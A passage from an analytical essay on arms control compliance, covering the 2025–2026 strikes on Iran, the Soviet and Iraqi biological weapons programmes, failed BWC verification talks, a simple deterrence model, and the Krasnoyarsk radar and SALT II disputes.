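The evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb was much thinner. Israel said it had intelligence of secret work on weapons but published little of it. The American Director of National Intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in June that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

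Israel claimed to be acting against an imminent threat, and the United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law professors, considered whether the June attack started a new war or continued an existing one. If Israel and Iran were already at war, Israel would not have had to show that another Iranian attack was imminent. The two countries had exchanged missile strikes in 2024, but the last of these came nearly eight months before the June attack.

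The G7 governments affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Russia, China and many Arab governments condemned the strikes. The Council had condemned the 1981 strike but did not condemn these. This time the United States, which could veto a condemnation, had taken part in the attack.

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again, killing Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and starting a longer war. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026), an advocacy paper, defends the attack as lawful pre-emptive self-defence against an imminent threat. More than 100 international lawyers disagreed in a letter reproduced in Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn*. They wrote that Iran had not attacked either country, the UN Security Council had not authorised force, and there was no evidence of an imminent threat.

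Other lawyers disagreed about how much other governments' reactions mattered. Cohen and Shany thought some Western states' mild or supportive responses reflected wider dissatisfaction with the law on the use of force, and suggested that the law had to adapt. Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton replied in *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, published by Just Security, that the attack clearly violated the Charter. The Times of Israel reported the view that the strikes could be moral even if they were legally doubtful. Some governments may have shared that view, so their silence is weak evidence that they accepted the legal claim.

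By November 2026, outsiders knew much less about Iran's nuclear programme because of the strikes. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but could not enter the bombed sites. The IAEA said in a 13 November report that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

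Before the war of June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* reports that Iran agreed to let inspectors in but cancelled the visit when Israel attacked. The IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

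Iran says it will not admit UN inspectors to its damaged nuclear sites until the war has permanently ended and the United States meets its conditions. Khaleej Times' *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister suspected the UN nuclear agency of wanting to measure how well American weapons had worked. According to the same report, the US military had offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme.

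### The risks of striking and the cost of waiting

Supporters of the strikes can point to the damage they did. Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued in November that it would have been easiest for President Trump to leave the problem to his successor. A later president might have faced an Iran with a finished bomb, which would have been far more dangerous to attack.

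Critics answer that uranium is easier to move than an enrichment plant, and that inspectors knew where the uranium was until the bombing started. If Iran still has it, a small hidden plant could enrich it to weapons grade. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that Iran built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). That explanation is only partly convincing, since Iran hid its Natanz plant from inspectors until 2002 and had its own reasons for secrecy. But being bombed gives a country another reason to hide whatever it rebuilds.

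The danger of escalation depends heavily on the target. Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981, and Sudan could not strike the United States. In 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and several Gulf states, and blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. The New Arab reported at least 8,000 deaths. Fighting in the Gulf was continuing on 18 November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The short war of June 2025 would have been a poor basis for predicting the harm caused by the next one.

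Mistaken uses of force are also harder to correct than mistaken sanctions. Washington released Idris's money after wrongly freezing it, but it could not give him back a working factory. Supporters of force reply that waiting can also be an irreversible mistake, if the suspected weapon is real and its owner uses it. The requirement of an imminent attack is meant to limit force to cases where the evidence is likely to be best, since preparations for an attack usually leave more traces than an intention to attack one day. That is less true of a nuclear missile already on its launcher, and may not be true at all of a germ weapon released in secret.

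Any state could invoke a looser rule, including the enemies of those who propose it. Iraq's foreign minister used much of his speech to the Council in 1981 to describe Israel's nuclear programme, including a reactor at Dimona that he said could produce enough plutonium for a bomb each year. Israel had no international inspectors there and had attacked Iraq five days before the speech. If a hostile government's progress towards a bomb justifies an attack, Iraq could have made much the same case for bombing Dimona.

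## Whether a breach can be established without inspections

In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the BWC by running a secret germ weapons programme and by helping to make and use toxin weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The administration was confident of both charges, but the BWC had no inspectors who could have checked them. The germ weapons programme did exist, and was much larger than Washington knew, but the charge about toxin weapons was probably false.

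Mistakes of this kind matter most to supporters of release and of force, because rearmament and air strikes are hard to undo.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972. Within about two years its leaders had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that openly made vaccines and medicines and secretly developed germ weapons. The Defence Ministry had its own institutes, and the Agriculture Ministry ran a programme on diseases of crops and livestock. Estimates of the total workforce in the late 1980s go as high as 60,000.

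Scientists at Obolensk, south of Moscow, bred bacteria that resisted antibiotics. Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, worked on smallpox, which the World Health Organization had declared eradicated in 1980. A former director of the plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, said it could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in 220 days. Its designers meant it to start production if war came, so there were few finished weapons to find in peacetime. American satellites photographed suspicious sites, but a fermentation plant looks much the same from above whatever it makes.

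### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. Reports from émigrés reached the West that autumn. The United States asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980, during the first BWC review conference. Moscow replied that the victims had caught the disease from infected meat.

This was a reasonable story, since anthrax occurs naturally in the region and people do catch it from sick cattle. Soviet health officials repeated it on a visit to the United States in 1988, and some American scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons.

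Better evidence came from two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, who had kept tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies, although the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. They published their findings with colleagues in 1993. Damage to the lungs and chest lymph nodes showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria, which infected meat could not explain.

Meselson visited the city twice with a team of researchers and in 1994 published a study in *Science* that traced the source of the outbreak. The team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died, and used records and interviews with families to work out where the patients had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running south from a military microbiology compound. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to about 50 km away. Weather records showed that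 the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the compound that day.

The 1994 study established where the anthrax came from but not why the army had it. The study estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram was released, though other specialists have argued for much more. A laboratory testing vaccines could have accidentally released an amount at the low end of that range, and the BWC permits work on anthrax for defence. Proof that the compound was making weapons had to come from someone who knew about the programme.

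### Defectors, protests and visits

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a network of institutes and work to make plague resistant to antibiotics. British officials found him credible, but he had seen only part of the programme, and a government that published his account would have had little physical evidence to support it.

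The British and American governments protested in private. Their ambassadors delivered a joint complaint in Moscow in May 1990, and President Bush and Margaret Thatcher each raised the subject with Gorbachev the following month. Both governments wanted his cooperation on German unification and nuclear arms, and they feared that a public accusation would strengthen his opponents. They did not suspend the BWC or take the matter to the Security Council. In public, the US government sounded fairly hopeful about Soviet behaviour. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts that the 1990 US compliance report credited the American demand for strict adherence with "positive" results.

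Gorbachev's government denied the charge but agreed to let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts kept some areas closed and gave evasive answers. At Obolensk the visitors found a test chamber whose steel walls had dents that looked to them like explosion marks. The hosts said workmen had made the dents with a hammer while fitting the door. At Vector, a scientist admitted to working with smallpox. The visitors left more convinced that the programme was offensive, but they had no proof that would have persuaded a sceptical government.

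Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, visited American sites with a Soviet team that December. He emigrated to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He and many of his colleagues had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. He later wrote that the abandoned buildings he saw persuaded him they were not, but that officials in Moscow still wanted the team to report that they were.

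The argument about the past ended after Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, confirmed in April 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed and ordered an end to work that violated the BWC. In May he told a newspaper that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which had happened while he was the Communist Party chief there. Confirmation came 20 years after the treaty was signed, and it required both the collapse of the Soviet state and a leader willing to embarrass his own army.

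In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a series of visits to check that the work had stopped, first at civilian sites and then at military ones. Teams visited civilian sites in all three countries in 1993 and 1994, and the Russians asked to see plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. But the governments could not agree on rules for military laboratories. Russia wanted equal access to foreign sites, the Americans and British worried about commercial secrets, and the visits lapsed in the mid-1990s. No foreign inspector has seen the main Russian military sites, including the compound at Sverdlovsk.

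### Yellow rain

The toxin accusation had the opposite outcome. Hmong refugees from Laos, who had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War, said that aircraft had sprayed their villages with a yellow substance and that people had bled and died. In September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence. A Minnesota laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The US government concluded that the Soviet Union was supplying toxin weapons to its allies, and estimated that the attacks had killed more than 6,000 people in Laos alone.

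Other laboratories could not repeat the result. British scientists found no such toxins in their samples, and the US Army's own chemical laboratory found none in most of the samples it tested. The yellow spots contained a lot of pollen, and in 1983 Meselson and others proposed that they were the droppings of wild honeybees, which defecate in large swarms. They saw a shower of bee droppings in Thailand the next year. An American government team sent to investigate the reports also had trouble confirming them, because some witnesses changed their accounts and others had only heard of the attacks secondhand.

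The evidence for a Soviet toxin weapon now looks very weak. As with the soil from al-Shifa, much depended on a laboratory result that other scientists could not confirm. The United States has never withdrawn the charge, however, and a few researchers still think some kind of chemical attack took place. The bee theory does not explain every death the refugees described. UN investigators might have helped if they had reached the villages quickly, but Laos did not let them in, and in 1982 they reported that they could neither prove the allegations nor dismiss them.

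### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991, after the Security Council demanded this as part of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War. The Council also created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and remove Iraq's banned weapons. Its inspectors could go anywhere, interview scientists, take samples and fly their own helicopters. They had far more power than any BWC inspectorate is likely to get.

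The inspectors still took four years to expose Iraq's biological programme. In 1991 Iraq admitted only to a little military research. The inspectors visited its main anthrax plant, Al Hakam, several times, and Iraq told them that it made animal feed. The decisive clue came from trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, in 1988. Its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes.

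Confronted with these figures, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced germ agents. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq feared what he might reveal and then admitted that it had made about 19,000 litres of botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax and had loaded some of this into bombs and missile warheads. UNSCOM destroyed Al Hakam in 1996.

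Iraq said it had destroyed the weapons in 1991, in secret and without proper records. UNSCOM could not confirm this, and its inspectors left in December 1998. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that every main part of the biological programme was active and that most of it was bigger than before the Gulf War. Much of this judgement relied on an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who said he had worked on germ laboratories mounted on trucks. German intelligence would not let the Americans question him.

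New UN inspectors arrived in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. They visited a site that Curveball had described and found a wall where his trucks would have had to pass. On 7 March 2003 their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of mobile laboratories. The United States and Britain invaded two weeks later. A team of about 1,400 Americans, Britons and Australians then searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its germ weapons in the early 1990s and that there was no sign of a biological weapons programme after 1996. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

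Saddam Hussein told the truth about destroying Iraq's banned weapons, but few people believed him because he had lied about so much else. Inspectors are better at detecting a government's lies about something that exists than at confirming that something no longer exists, especially if the government destroyed the evidence along with the weapons.

### What the United States alleges now

American officials still make accusations about biological weapons every year. The US State Department (2025) report on arms control compliance in 2024 raises suspicions about four countries, but its assessments of them differ.

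| Country | Finding | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and violates Articles I and II | Renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, incomplete declarations, secrecy laws, the Soviet past |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and violates Articles I and II | Technical capability, dual-use purchases, no annual declaration since 1990 |
| China | Research "raises concerns"; not enough information to say whether it eliminated its old programme | Military research on toxins, silence about two former production sites |
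| Iran | Activities "raise concerns"; has not abandoned its intention to develop agents for offensive purposes | Toxin research, production capacity, only two declarations since 2011, both incomplete |

For Russia and North Korea, the public report's word is "assesses", which American intelligence agencies use for a judgment as opposed to an established fact. In their own papers, the agencies usually add whether their confidence is high, moderate or low, but the public report gives no such rating. According to the report, more information may exist at a higher classification, but most governments cannot see material at that level.

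It is more candid about Iran, acknowledging that some permitted health research and drug production is difficult to tell from prohibited work, and that it is unclear whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said an earlier edition stopped just short of accusing China, Iran and Russia of violations. The finding on Russia has since changed from a concern to a violation. The Americans may have better intelligence, or worse relations with Moscow may have made them more willing to accuse it openly, and an outsider cannot tell which.

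Part of the case against Russia and China is that neither has shown that it destroyed its past biological weapons. This is a fair complaint, because Article II of the Biological Weapons Convention required every party to destroy its weapons or convert them to peaceful use. But it is much weaker evidence that a programme still exists, since Iraq could not prove it had destroyed its weapons either, although it had. The renovated buildings at Sergiyev Posad are stronger evidence, though a laboratory for defence against smallpox would also need renovating. Russia may well have an offensive programme, and its long record of deception makes that easier to believe, but the published evidence would not be enough to justify another party's rearming.

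### An illustration of what inspections add

A simple calculation shows how much an inspection could help. The rates are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that a state is suspected of a breach in 1,000 cases, and that the state is cheating in 10% of them. Intelligence flags 70% of the cheating states and 10% of the innocent ones.

That gives 100 cheats, of whom 70 are flagged, and 900 innocent states, of which 90 are flagged. Of the 160 flagged states only 70 are guilty:

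P(cheat | flagged) = (0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.07 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 44%

If intelligence is seven times as likely to flag a cheat as an innocent state, most of its flags are still wrong, because there are so many more innocent states than cheats. Such a flag is a good reason to ask questions. But a government that used it to justify a countermeasure would probably be breaking the law, and a government that bombed because of it would probably hit an innocent country.

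Now suppose inspectors visit all 160 flagged states. They find signs of a violation in 63 of the cheats (90%) and wrongly report signs in an average of 4.5 of the innocent states (5%). The chance that a state flagged by both intelligence and inspectors is guilty is 63 ÷ 67.5, or about 93%.

The answer also depends on how common cheating was to begin with.

| Share of suspects who cheat | Guilty if intelligence flags it | Guilty if inspectors then find signs | Guilty if inspectors then find nothing |
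|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5% | 72% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 44% | 93% | 8% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 99% | 42% |

The last row helps to explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A government that starts out thinking a suspect is 50% likely to be cheating, and then receives damning intelligence, will still put the chance at 42% after a clean inspection. American officials started out more than 50% sure that Iraq was cheating.

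The calculation assumes that inspectors and intelligence agencies make mistakes independently. Their mistakes are often related, and the more closely related they are, the less a second source adds to the first. A well-hidden programme may escape both, and inspectors may misread an innocent plant because a defector has told them what to look for.

### The failed protocol

The parties to the BWC have tried for 35 years to get inspections or something close to them. In 1991, with the Soviet programme and Iraq in mind, their third review conference set up a group of government experts, VEREX, to study whether verification was scientifically possible. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures, ranging from reading scientific journals and using satellites to interviewing staff and taking samples. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some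 could increase confidence in compliance, especially in combination. They did not estimate how often inspectors would detect a violation.

In 1994 a special conference assigned a new group to negotiate a binding protocol. By March 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. The text would have required parties to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants. A new organisation would have briefly visited a random selection of them, asked for clarification when a declaration looked wrong, and investigated suspected violations.

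On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected both the draft protocol and the approach behind it. The Bush administration thought site visits would not catch a determined cheat, who would not declare the site or would clean it first, and that they would expose biodefence work and the secrets of American drug companies. Most allies also had misgivings about the draft, but thought a weak protocol was better than none. The other parties were unwilling to go on without the United States, and the negotiations collapsed. At the review conference that December the Americans proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

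The American objection to the visits was stronger than the critics acknowledged. The draft would have given the host a lot of control over what visitors saw, and Russia had just shown how a reluctant host could obstruct a visit. But states held no negotiations on a better inspection system for the next two decades.

### The AI proposal and the current talks

The United States appeared to change its position on 23 September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". NTI called the announcement welcome and timely, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw it as a meaningful opportunity to strengthen the treaty. According to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, American diplomats later invited other countries to join the initiative at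 the General Assembly's committee on disarmament.

The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* is much less favourable. The White House published no plan, and the subject took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke about the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help governments to fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not explain how, and he did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end. The speakers avoided a question about how to establish that an AI system worked.

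AI could help inspectors decide where to go, but it would not remove the need for them. Software that searches purchase records might have detected Iraq's 39 tonnes of growth medium years before UNSCOM did. But even a very accurate search through many innocent laboratories will produce false alarms. If a system checked 50,000 laboratories and wrongly flagged 1% of them, someone would have to visit 500 innocent laboratories to clear them.

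Negotiations on verification have resumed in a working group that the 2022 review conference created. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification as one of seven subjects in the group's mandate. The group was supposed to finish in December 2025 but did not, and Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that should have followed. The Trench reports that the draft proposed another working group, open to all parties, to develop verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones.

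The group met again from 17 to 21 August 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on a body to review scientific developments, but continued deep disagreement over controls on the transfer of materials and technology. Some governments want easier access to biological equipment, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that could help a weapons programme. After the August meeting, the group had only its final session, five days in December 2026, to negotiate before the next review conference in 2027. Even if the group finishes on time and the conference accepts its draft, the parties will have agreed only to continue discussing verification.

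### Whether biological activity can be verified at all

Sceptics argue first that germs are harder to track than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and notice if some has gone missing, but bacteria multiply, so a cheat can keep a vial and grow tonnes from it later. The same fermenter can make vaccine one week and a weapon the next. In 1999 and 2000 an American defence agency tested how easily someone could build a small germ plant. Its team bought commercial equipment, set it up in Nevada and made a harmless substitute for anthrax, apparently without attracting anyone's attention.

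Advances in biology have made breaches harder to establish. In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council, Zakaria and Naik (2025) accept that nobody can verify all biological research. They warn against concentrating on lists of known pathogens, or on the few laboratories with the highest level of containment, because a violator could use a network of small laboratories.

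Supporters of verification answer that a weapons programme requires much more than a vial of germs. An army needs people to produce, dry and store the germs, bombs or sprayers to deliver them, places to test them and troops trained to handle them. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in this work, and Iraq filled warheads. The VEREX experts were right that several weak clues can together provide strong evidence, as Iraq's imports, its false story about animal feed and its missing records eventually did. Inspectors could also help a state that faces a false accusation. When Russia complained about Ukraine's laboratories in 2022, Ukraine had no independent inspectors to send into them.

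The two sides are partly arguing about different standards of detection. Inspectors will probably never be able to show that no one in a country is growing a few flasks of anthrax. They have a much better chance of finding a programme big enough to matter in a war, which was the standard that American and Soviet negotiators set for missiles. The gap between these standards may be shrinking, though, because if a small team can now make what once took an institute, a programme could be militarily important and still too small to find.

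Zakaria and Naik suggest that a BWC body combine declarations, health reports, open-source intelligence and some visits to place each country on a scale from full compliance to purposeful non-compliance, rather than seek a yes-or-no answer. This is a sensible way to find countries that need help with laboratory safety, which is part of its purpose, but it is less useful to a government deciding whether to retaliate. Several of the warning signs they list, such as unusual outbreaks, crowded hospitals and a sudden expansion of medical countermeasures, would also appear in any natural pandemic. If signs like these led inspectors to suspect 30% of innocent states instead of the 5% in the earlier example, a positive finding would raise the chance of guilt from 44% to only 70%.

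Trials could measure those error rates, at least roughly. Governments held trial inspections in the 1990s, but mostly at sites where nothing was hidden, so they learned how much an inspection disrupts a factory and very little about how often inspectors would catch cheating. A better trial would use many working vaccine plants, breweries and laboratories. The organisers would secretly set up production of a harmless bacterium at some of them, give those sites a cover story and time to clean up, and ask foreign inspectors to identify them.

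The trial would have to be big. If inspectors visited 20 innocent sites and raised no false alarms, their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To show that it was no more than 5%, they would need to visit about 59 without a false alarm. Volunteers would also probably hide production less well than a government with an army and a secret police, so the trial would probably overstate the share of real cheats that inspectors would catch. If the inspectors did little better than chance even against volunteers, that would show the sceptics were right that biology cannot be verified. If they found most of the hidden production and seldom accused an innocent brewery, the sceptics' position would be hard to defend.

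## Whether responses change what violators do

In January 1961, while diplomats were arguing over how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" He thought the debate neglected how to respond to violations, which mattered because a government that expects to avoid or withstand the penalty will cheat even if it is almost certain to be caught.

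Iklé had set out the argument a year earlier in a RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960), which listed four things a violator might fear: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without a treaty, and measures that go further. He expected world opinion to have little effect because people would soon forget the violation. According to the summary of Iklé's 1961 article in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001), sanctions might restrain a cautious government but not an adventurous one, and the injured country might drop them to protect a policy it cared about more.

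A response that only restores the military balance is a flawed deterrent, because the violator gains if the cheating goes unnoticed and is otherwise no worse off than if there had been no treaty. Iklé described the violator's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He wanted the injured country to go further and build up its forces until the violator regretted cheating, which meant higher military spending and the risk of an arms race. He doubted this would work in practice. The same flaw is a problem for the view that a breach releases the other parties, since release by itself only restores the balance. For biological weapons it may not even do that, because, as Roberts points out, the United States would not answer a Russian violation by rebuilding the arsenal it gave up in 1969.

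### A simple model of deterrence

Suppose cheating brings a government a one-off gain, g. The other parties detect it with probability p, and from the next period on they impose a loss of L in every period. The government discounts the future by a factor δ, so that with δ = 0.9 it counts a loss next year as 90% of the same loss today. Its expected losses are pLδ next year, pLδ² the year after, and so on. Adding them up, cheating pays unless

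g ≤ p × L × δ/(1−δ)

With δ = 0.9 and L = 1, the threat deters violations with a gain of up to 7.2 if the chance of detection is 80%, but only up to 0.45 if it is 5%. Other changes can weaken the threat nearly as much.

| Situation (L = 1) | Largest gain the threat deters |
|---|---|
| 80% detection, certain and permanent penalty | 7.2 |
| 5% detection, certain and permanent penalty | 0.45 |
| 80% detection, but only a one-in-four chance that anyone responds | 1.8 |
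| 80% detection, but the penalty ends after three periods | 1.95 |
| 80% detection, but the government cares little about the future (δ = 0.5) | 0.8 |

The third and fourth rows contain Iklé's argument. Good inspectors achieve little if the other parties rarely respond or soon lose interest.

A treaty without inspectors is closer to the second row. To deter the same gain of 7.2 with a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be 16 times as heavy, and an innocent state punished by mistake would also suffer 16 times as much. Mistaken punishment also weakens deterrence, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If the other parties punish innocent states with probability f, the largest gain the treaty can deter falls to (p − f) × L × δ/(1−δ). With f = 2%, the treaty with good detection still deters gains up to about 7.0, while the one with poor detection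 and the heavier penalty deters gains only up to 4.3.

Very heavy threats are also hard to believe. A government that threatened war over a suspicious laboratory would probably not follow through, and a violator would know that. The model leaves out much else, including leaders who misjudge the odds, but it suggests looking at what the violator in a real case stood to gain and what it expected to happen if others found out.

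### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, whose location broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, is the best-known violation that ended in compliance. The Soviet leadership reportedly chose the site in 1979. Former officials say that planners first considered Norilsk, in the Arctic, where the treaty would have allowed a radar, but that building on permafrost in such a remote place would have been difficult and expensive. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), these officials say Moscow knew the Krasnoyarsk site would violate the treaty. One of the radar's two buildings was to be 270 feet tall, so Moscow also expected American satellites to find it, but thought Washington would treat the matter as a technicality. In the model's terms, p was close to 1 and the expected L was close to 0.

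American intelligence found the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in July 1983, and the United States raised it that autumn in the commission that handled disputes under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet delegation defended it as a space-tracking radar, though officials in Moscow knew it was not. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in a staff note, later published by the National Security Archive, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland.

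Moscow spent four years trying to avoid dismantling the whole radar. In October 1985 it offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and England. In September 1987 it let three members of Congress and some journalists tour the site and take more than 1,000 photographs. The next month, according to Hoffman (2010) in *The Glasnost tours*, Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year, and Shultz answered that only dismantling would do. In November, the ministers in charge of Soviet arms control policy advised holding out for American concessions. As a last resort, they would remove the radar's equipment if the United States promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. In September 1988 Gorbachev suggested turning the site into an international space centre.

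Washington refused every offer. In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the ministers' memo two years earlier. Workers began taking the radar apart in May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

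The United States had done surprisingly little apart from refusing to conclude a treaty on strategic weapons. Koch and colleagues found no sign that it considered economic sanctions, and none of the military measures President Reagan announced in 1986 was aimed specifically at the radar. The Defense Department wanted to declare a material breach in August 1988, but the State Department opposed it. Two days before leaving office, Reagan wrote in his diary that there was no time left to make the change, according to the *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian. In March 1987 he had called compliance an "essential prerequisite" for future agreements, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty with the radar still standing. The United States kept to that condition only for strategic weapons, saying from 1988 that it could not conclude the START treaty, which would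 cut long-range missiles and bombers, while the radar existed.

Koch and colleagues credit the Soviet decision to dismantle the radar mostly to American firmness and partly to Gorbachev. Podvig and Woolf put more weight on both governments' desire for further treaties. Shevardnadze said that dismantling the radar would save the ABM Treaty, open the way to a strategic arms agreement and entitle Moscow to a clear answer about the American radars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He had reason to stress what the concession gained, but Washington had also said these things were at risk.

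Neither the change of leader nor American pressure can fully explain why the Soviet Union gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar. Gorbachev had been in office for four and a half years before he conceded. American pressure worked on a leader who wanted START and lower military spending, and it might have achieved nothing with one who wanted neither. The radar was also unfinished and of doubtful military value, so the Soviet Union lost little by giving it up.

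### The end of SALT II restraint

The United States did more than complain about other alleged Soviet violations. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited each side to a combined total of 1,320 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles and bombers carrying cruise missiles. The Senate never ratified it. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986), Reagan recalled deciding in 1982 not to undercut the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. His administration then accused the Soviet Union of breaking SALT II, chiefly by testing a second new type of intercontinental missile and by encrypting data from missile tests.

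On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would base the size of its forces on the Soviet threat and ignore the SALT limits. The United States went over the limit on 28 November, when its 131st bomber fitted for cruise missiles landed at an air base in Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*.

The decision did not bring the Soviet Union back into compliance. Early in 1987 Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, still described the SALT agreements as ones "which the Soviets continued to violate" in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Carlucci)*. A Soviet spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *SALT Violation Will Hurt Talks, Kremlin Asserts* said that nothing fatal would happen to Soviet security and that there was "no reason for us to hurry up with any action". Gorbachev called the decision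 a "major mistake" that would make new agreements harder to reach, but his warning turned out to be wrong, since he signed the INF Treaty in December 1987.

Reagan's decision to drop the SALT II limits was a weak test of whether penalties work, because the penalty was so small. He had promised not to deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union had. SALT II would also have expired at the end of 1985 anyway, so Moscow could not have counted on its limits for long.

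Reagan may have had aims other than enforcement when he decided to break the SALT II limit. In a 1987 directive, *National Security Decision Directive 260* (State Department Office of the Historian), he gave Soviet violations as his primary reason. But De Santis (1986), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, thought some officials hoped the Soviet Union would become more stubborn, which would free the United States to build what it liked. A senior official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Break SALT II Limit on Friday* suggested that the president also wanted to avoid looking weak during the scandal over arms sales to Iran. If the aim was to escape the limits, continued Soviet violations did not mean the policy had failed.

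### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it was a party to the Geneva Protocol. The United States blamed the Syrian government and prepared air strikes. On 31 August President Obama asked Congress to approve them, two days after the British parliament voted against taking part.

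Congress seemed likely to refuse too, but Syria could not be sure it would. On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria agreed. It joined the convention within days and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had removed the last of them by late June 2014.

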